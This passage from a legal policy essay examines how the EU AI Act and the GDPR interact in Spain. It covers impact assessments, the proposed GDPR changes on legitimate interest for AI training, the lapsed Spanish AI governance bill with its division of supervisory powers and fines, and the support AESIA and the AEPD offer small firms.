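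The AI Act also requires some public disclosure of impact assessments, which the GDPR does not. Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión explain that public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database and include summaries of both assessments. They do not have to include the summaries for systems used in policing, migration and border control.

A search found no comments by Martínez on Article 27. The Spanish administrative lawyer Carlón Ruiz, in *A Brief Compass for the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sees the article as a way for public bodies to consider whether to introduce a system at all. For the council, that means comparing the AI with simpler options, such as hiring two more caseworkers.

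CECU, a Spanish federation of consumer groups, wants the people affected to take part in that decision. Its *Por una aplicación efectiva del artículo 27 del Reglamento de IA* (2025) draws on existing assessment methods and interviews with ten experts. CECU fears that organisations will treat Article 27 as a form to fill in. It criticises data protection impact assessments because they are often minimal, unpublished and done without public participation.

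One of its examples is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. According to CECU, the system used variables that stood in for ethnic origin and disproportionately affected migrants and people on low incomes. A Dutch court found it incompatible with the right to privacy. CECU argues that early participation helps identify such risks before they cause harm.

This addresses one weakness of the risk matrix well, which is that it can only score harms that someone has thought of. In the council's example, a tenant might point out that people who sublet a room often have no written lease. The system would refuse them all, a problem nobody at the council had listed.

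CECU goes further and wants affected groups to be able to stop a deployment. Article 27 of the AI Act gives them no such power and does not even require consultation. Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires the controller to seek people's views, but only "where appropriate". CECU makes a stronger case for early consultation than for a veto, which would also raise the questions of who may speak for future applicants and why that group should overrule an elected council.

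### Is a firm that fails the GDPR ready for AI?

In the January 2025 interview with datos.gob.es, Martínez says companies should ask whether they are ready for AI before asking whether they need it. In European projects, he has worked with small and medium-sized companies that expected AI to work as soon as they plugged it in. Some of them did not even comply with data protection law.

He worries less about large companies because they already have compliance departments, advisers and routines for data protection, which they can extend to AI. Their teams will have to add tasks such as labelling data, validating data sets and building prototypes, but he thinks companies can standardise this work too.

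The claim is convincing for any company that wants to use AI on personal data, because the company cannot properly assess a system that relies on customer data without knowing what data it holds, why it holds them and when it should delete them. The connection is also a formal requirement for some providers. If a high-risk system processes personal data, Annex V of the AI Act requires the provider to state in its declaration of conformity that the system complies with the GDPR.

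Martínez's claim is too broad as a general rule. A factory that uses AI to find cracks in metal parts may be technically ready even if its customer mailing list breaks the GDPR, and a company with excellent privacy procedures may have nobody who can judge whether a model is accurate. He bases the claim on experience and gives no figures, so readers can't tell from it how common the problem is among Spanish companies.

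### Cotino's objection

Martínez presents AI compliance as a continuation of a process that companies already know. But Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, his fellow constitutional lawyer at Valencia and now president of the AEPD, predicted that organisations would have difficulty complying with both the GDPR and the future AI Act. In *Ni los desarrolladores de inteligencia artificial, ni los sistemas autónomos son ángeles* (2022), he wrote that the two laws seemed to take no account of each other.

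Cotino was writing about the draft Act in June 2022, and even then he overstated the problem. The Commission's 2021 proposal already required users of high-risk systems to use the provider's information in their data protection impact assessments. Parliament and the Council later added Article 27 and linked it to those assessments.

His practical point is still valid because the two laws divide responsibility differently. In the council's case, the software company is the provider under the AI Act and may be a "processor" under the GDPR, meaning that it handles data on the council's behalf. If it also uses the applications to improve its own model, it becomes a controller for that purpose. The contract has to cover all these roles.

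"High risk" also means different things in the two laws. The AI Act defines it mainly through lists of products and purposes, whereas under the GDPR it depends on how a particular use of data could affect people. A shop's system for profiling customers may therefore need a data protection impact assessment even though it is not high-risk under the AI Act.

Cotino and Martínez largely agree on method. Cotino thinks the GDPR's model of assessing risks and adding safeguards is the most effective one for AI. But he thinks data protection law has reached its limits, because it protects individuals while AI often affects whole groups, sometimes without using personal data. He wants assessments to cover many kinds of risk, including harm to society and the environment. Martínez is right that companies can reuse their GDPR routines, but Cotino's objection shows why their existing GDPR paperwork is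 not enough.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR for AI training

The most disputed part of the Commission's separate proposal to amend the GDPR concerns "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets an organisation process personal data without consent. The organisation must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

A new Article 88c would govern the use of this basis for developing and operating AI. The proposed safeguards include greater transparency and an unconditional right to object, according to a document from the Council of the EU. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a presentation, reports that the EU's data protection authorities saw no need for the new article but supported the proposals on impact assessments. The Commission wants these assessments to be done more uniformly across the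 EU, according to datos.gob.es.

In April 2026, member states opposed the article, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October they agreed on a text that accepts its main idea. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

Under the Council's text, as Cornelißen (2026) describes it in *Daten-Omnibus*, companies could rely on legitimate interest for AI but would still have to weigh it against people's rights. People could object to the use of their data whatever the legal basis. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only if they got there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

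Many AI companies already rely on legitimate interest, so the change is smaller than it may seem, although lawyers dispute whether this is lawful. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank, welcomes the proposal because it would remove this uncertainty. Privacy campaigners see it as a threat, and noyb's *AI* (2026) says the Council's text creates massive loopholes. The proposal's effect will depend largely on how strictly authorities and courts apply the balancing test, and on whether people can still object effectively once a company has trained its model.

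The new rule would do little for the council in the example, because the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interest when they perform their tasks. It would also do little for medical AI, because hospitals and researchers collect health data deliberately. They may benefit more from the Council's proposal on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name. A developer that received coded mammograms and could not identify the patients would not be handling personal data, but a hospital that held the key still would.

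Martínez's 2019 article, his interview and his September 2025 post don't comment on the proposal because they predate it. In 2023 he called explicit consent ineffective, but that doesn't show whether he would want stricter limits on AI training or an easier legal basis for it. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Until they agree on a law, companies that train AI on personal data must comply with the current GDPR.

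## Enforcement in Spain: AESIA, the data protection agency and support for small firms

Spain enforces the GDPR through its data protection agency, the AEPD, which has more than thirty years of practice. It set up a second agency, AESIA, for the AI Act before the Act was law. The AEPD can fine companies that break the GDPR. AESIA probably cannot fine anyone yet, because the bill that would have given it that power lapsed in autumn 2026. Martínez worries less about fines than about whether the two agencies will help small companies comply.

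### What the two agencies can do now

The government created AESIA in August 2023 through *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), almost a year before the AI Act entered into force. AESIA is a state agency based in A Coruña, with its own legal personality, assets and management. It comes under the ministry responsible for digital transformation, through the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. The decree's preamble gives it a supportive as well as a supervisory role. AESIA was to write practical guides to the European rules, help organisations adapt, run test environments and award voluntary quality seals until the rules applied.

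The AEPD is an independent authority whose powers come from the GDPR. It can demand information, inspect premises, order an organisation to stop processing personal data and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. It can use these powers on AI systems that process personal data without any separate AI legislation. For example, the AI Act bans employers from using software that infers workers' emotions from their faces, but the AEPD can already investigate this practice as a use of personal data.

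The AI Act also gives data protection authorities their own tasks. Under Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems in Annex III. If that isn't enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority, the body that checks AI systems on the market, to organise a test. For high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, Article 74(8) requires member states to give market surveillance to the data protection authority or to another body with equivalent guarantees of independence.

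Spain has not passed a statute on penalties for the AI Act. According to the government's own bill, only a statute can define infringements, grade the penalties and decide who imposes them, so a company that AESIA fined today would have a strong argument on appeal. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, but that is only when the Act's chapter on penalties started to apply.

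The AI Act's prohibitions and new transparency duties apply, but Spain has no settled way to punish breaches of them under the Act itself. De la Serna (2026) points out in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that the EU has postponed the protection against AI tools used in employment and migration. The gap therefore affects fewer duties than it might have.

### The bill and its division of powers

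The Council of Ministers sent the bill on the good use and governance of AI to Congress on 26 May 2026 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). The parliamentary gazette, the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, published it as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026) on 12 June. Congress sent it to the Committee on Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation, with amendments due by 30 June.

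On 5 October the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called an early election for 29 November. In *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario*, Caballero (2026) listed the regulation of AI among the laws that would therefore not pass. Only proposals from the regions and from citizens survive the dissolution of parliament (Europa Press, *Herencia para el nuevo Congreso*, 2026). The next government can reuse the text but will have to present it as a new bill. If the bill remains an organic law, the type Spain requires for developing fundamental rights, it will need an absolute majority in Congress.

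The lapsed bill is still the best guide to how Spain may organise supervision. It divided the work by sector:

| Authority | Main AI systems it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Banned manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition; high-risk systems in employment, education, critical infrastructure and most essential services; transparency duties |
| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Banned scraping of facial images and banned biometric categorisation; high-risk systems in migration and border control; most other biometric identification |
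| General Council of the Judiciary | Banned crime prediction and banned live facial recognition by police; high-risk systems in policing and the courts |
| Banco de España and the securities regulator, CNMV | Credit scoring by the firms they already supervise |
| Directorate-General for Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product authorities | AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

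The government's reason for this design was expertise, since a bank supervisor understands credit scoring better than a new AI agency would. The drawback is that one system can have several supervisors. A company that sells recruitment software would answer to AESIA for the software and to the AEPD for the applicants' data. The Labour Inspectorate, whose functions the bill preserved, could also inspect an employer that used the software.

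The bill included measures to limit the confusion. Anyone could complain through a single contact point at AESIA, which had ten working days to forward the complaint to the right authority. An authority had to ask for another's opinion before making a decision that affected the other's responsibilities. If a product authority reported that it lacked the money, staff or technical means to supervise AI, AESIA would take over that supervision.

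AESIA would also chair a joint commission to exchange information and promote common criteria. But the commission's decisions would not bind the judiciary's council or independent authorities such as the AEPD. A company could therefore follow AESIA's reading of a rule and later find that the AEPD took a different view of the same system.

### Fines, and a breach of Article 26(2)

The bill sorted infringements into three categories and divided the most serious one in two:

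| Category | Example | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious: prohibited practices | Social scoring | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Very serious: other | Failing to report a serious incident | €15 million or 3% |
| Serious | Using a high-risk system without competent human oversight | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Minor | Giving an authority incomplete information | €500,000 or 0.5% |

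The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies, but authorities could apply the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. For a serious infringement, a recruitment agency with a turnover of €4 million would risk a fine of at most €40,000, while a multinational with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €20 million.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires oversight to be assigned to competent and trained people. Martínez wrote in 2025 that the planned Spanish law treats a breach of this duty as a serious infringement. The only text available then was the government's first draft, the *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*. His statement also holds for the 2026 bill, which lists this breach as *grave* (serious) in Article 21.2(b).

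In Spanish law, though, *grave* is the middle category, below *muy grave*. The bill's maximum fine for a *grave* infringement is half the €15 million, and a third of the percentage of turnover, that the AI Act allows for breaches of Article 26. The bill lists no infringement for Article 4, the general duty to support AI literacy. An employer that trained nobody would risk a fine under the bill only if the lack of training led to another breach, such as incompetent oversight of a high-risk system.

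Public bodies would be exempt from fines. Instead, the supervising authority would declare the infringement, issue a warning and order corrections, and the people responsible might face disciplinary action. This exemption covers many of the organisations that Martínez writes about, including public hospitals and universities. A private clinic could still be fined for making the same mistake with a diagnostic system as a public hospital.

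The bill was more lenient with minor infringements. A company that admitted the breach and corrected it in time would receive a formal warning, which the authority would not publish. A small company that had misunderstood its duties could benefit from this, but not if it had failed to organise human oversight, which is a serious breach.

Any new bill will also need updating, because its list of very serious infringements contains the AI Act's eight original prohibitions but not the two that the Omnibus added. AESIA would supervise new prohibitions by default, but it would have difficulty imposing a fine without a matching infringement in the statute.

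### Is AESIA independent enough?

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias. An agency under a ministry can meet that standard in its daily work if ministers don't interfere in individual cases. The standard is harder to meet when the agency has to supervise the government itself, for example a ministry that uses AI to decide on benefits.

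According to the bill's preamble, policing, borders, justice and democracy need an authority with special guarantees of independence, which is why the bill assigns supervision of AI in border control to the AEPD and in the courts to the judiciary's council. Yet one of the bill's final provisions makes AESIA the supervisor of high-risk AI used in democratic processes, such as systems intended to influence how people vote, even though Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires the same guarantees there. AESIA is a poor choice for this role because it comes under a government ministry, and the government has an interest in election results.

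The bill partly addressed this by providing for AESIA to become one of the public-law entities in Article 84 of Spain's law on the public sector within six months of the bill's approval. That article covers both independent authorities and bodies that depend on a ministry, including state agencies, which AESIA already is. The preamble does not specify which form AESIA would take, so the promised change would not by itself have made the agency independent.

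In his January 2025 interview, Martínez mentions AESIA and the ministry together, as bodies that should support companies, but does not discuss the agency's independence. The models for AI legislation he named in 2023 rely on independent authorities. That principle would favour a more independent AESIA, though he wrote before the government created the agency.

### His criticism of the regulators

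Martínez has criticised data protection authorities since at least 2019, when he blamed their approach more than the legislation for holding back Spanish projects. He complains that authorities tell organisations what they did wrong without showing them a workable way to do it right, but he does not want weaker protection.

Martínez applied this to ChatGPT in the 2023 article. He considered it perfectly legitimate that authorities in countries such as Italy and Canada had opened audits of the service, but he worried that they were not promoting general frameworks or a coordinated, predictable approach for the whole industry. He also described the EU as constrained by its own interpretation of the rules, which he thought discouraged research and new companies. He did credit the AEPD for its part in the 2009 Madrid Resolution, an attempt to agree on global privacy standards.

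Part of this complaint was soon out of date. On 13 April 2023, the day after the article appeared, the AEPD opened its own investigation into OpenAI, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT. In December 2024 the Board adopted a general opinion on AI models, which explains when a model counts as anonymous and how a developer can justify training on personal data. This is the kind of common framework Martínez had asked for, but it leaves many questions to case-by-case assessment, so a developer still cannot be sure of the result in advance.

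In the interview that became datos.gob.es' *Inteligencia artificial y datos* (2025), Martínez describes two possible futures, both of which he says come from his experience in data protection. If the AI and data protection authorities cannot find workable solutions and impose a standard of excellence that companies and universities cannot reach, he foresees "a very dark future". If they treat regulation as dynamic and help organisations build the necessary skills, he thinks European products can compete because they are safe and reliable.

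His criticism carries some weight because he worked at the AEPD and has since had to arrange compliance for research projects. That compliance work also means he would benefit if the authorities were more flexible. Neither the 2023 article nor the interview cites a decision that stopped a worthwhile project, so it is hard to judge whether the authorities were too strict or the projects were badly prepared.

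### Small firms and student entrepreneurs

Martínez teaches future AI entrepreneurs in undergraduate and postgraduate courses. When they meet the ethical and legal requirements, he says, "the world comes crashing down on them". He says they find no support, or none that they can see, unless they raise more investment than they can manage. They also lack step-by-step models that would make compliance at least feasible, in his account.

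He therefore asks AESIA and the ministry for practical guidance, models that a beginner can follow, and public investment. Without these, he expects only companies with enough capital to be able to comply. He first describes them as foreign companies, an outcome that would defeat the EU's aim of digital sovereignty. His fellow interviewee, Carmen Torrijos, replies that they would be able to comply because of their size, not their nationality, and he agrees.

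The argument is strongest for a start-up that develops medical AI, because the company must document its data, run a quality management system and usually pay a notified body before it earns anything from the product. The argument is much weaker for a small shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers, because the AI Act requires little of the shop beyond transparency and some attention to staff AI literacy. Most small companies will buy AI instead of developing it, so the danger Martínez describes is greater for the supply of European AI than for its use.

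The Act itself gives small companies priority in regulatory sandboxes, and they normally pay nothing to take part. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act. Without this protection, a company might hesitate to ask for help, because it would have to show its weaknesses to the body that can punish it.

Small firms can find advice more easily than funding. The government announced €180 million to speed up the adoption of AI in companies, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno reparte 180 millones para acelerar la implantación de la IA* (2026). This partly meets Martínez's call for public investment, but a subsidy for adopting AI mainly helps companies that use it, rather than start-ups that need to test and document a high-risk system.

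Martínez also sees shared data as a form of public support, because small companies rarely have enough of their own. He mentions the European Health Data Space and the EU's other plans for data sharing, though he isn't sure they will succeed. At the Hospital La Fe in Valencia, researchers are using mammograms of women who later developed cancer to test whether a model can find early signs that a radiologist missed. A start-up could not assemble such a collection of images by itself, however good the guidance it received.

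Martínez also wants public policies for workers whose sectors may disappear, and he wants schools to teach computational thinking. AESIA can contribute training material, but these are tasks for governments with education and employment budgets.

### What the authorities have offered

Lorenzo Cotino, the AEPD's president, says his agency exists to facilitate AI with safeguards and rejects the idea that it obstructs the technology. The agency's policy on generative AI for its own staff partly supports him, because it gives other public bodies a worked example of how to approve and control these tools. In February 2026 the AEPD also published guidance on how organisations can use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) in compliance with the GDPR.

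AESIA's main contribution is the 16 guides it published in December 2025, based on Spain's pilot sandbox, for which the government had selected twelve high-risk projects. The guides include checklists and cover the main duties for high-risk systems, from risk management and human oversight to technical documentation. They are close to the "guided models" that Martínez had asked for eleven months earlier. By publishing them, AESIA also carried out a task that the 2023 decree had given it.

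The guides are not binding and are written mainly for organisations that already know their system is high-risk. A student with an idea for a diagnostic app must first work out whether it is a medical device, which authority is responsible and what an assessment will cost. A short decision guide written jointly by AESIA, the AEPD and the medical devices agency would help that student more than another document from each of them. The bill's joint commission could have prepared one, but the three agencies don't need a new law to do so.
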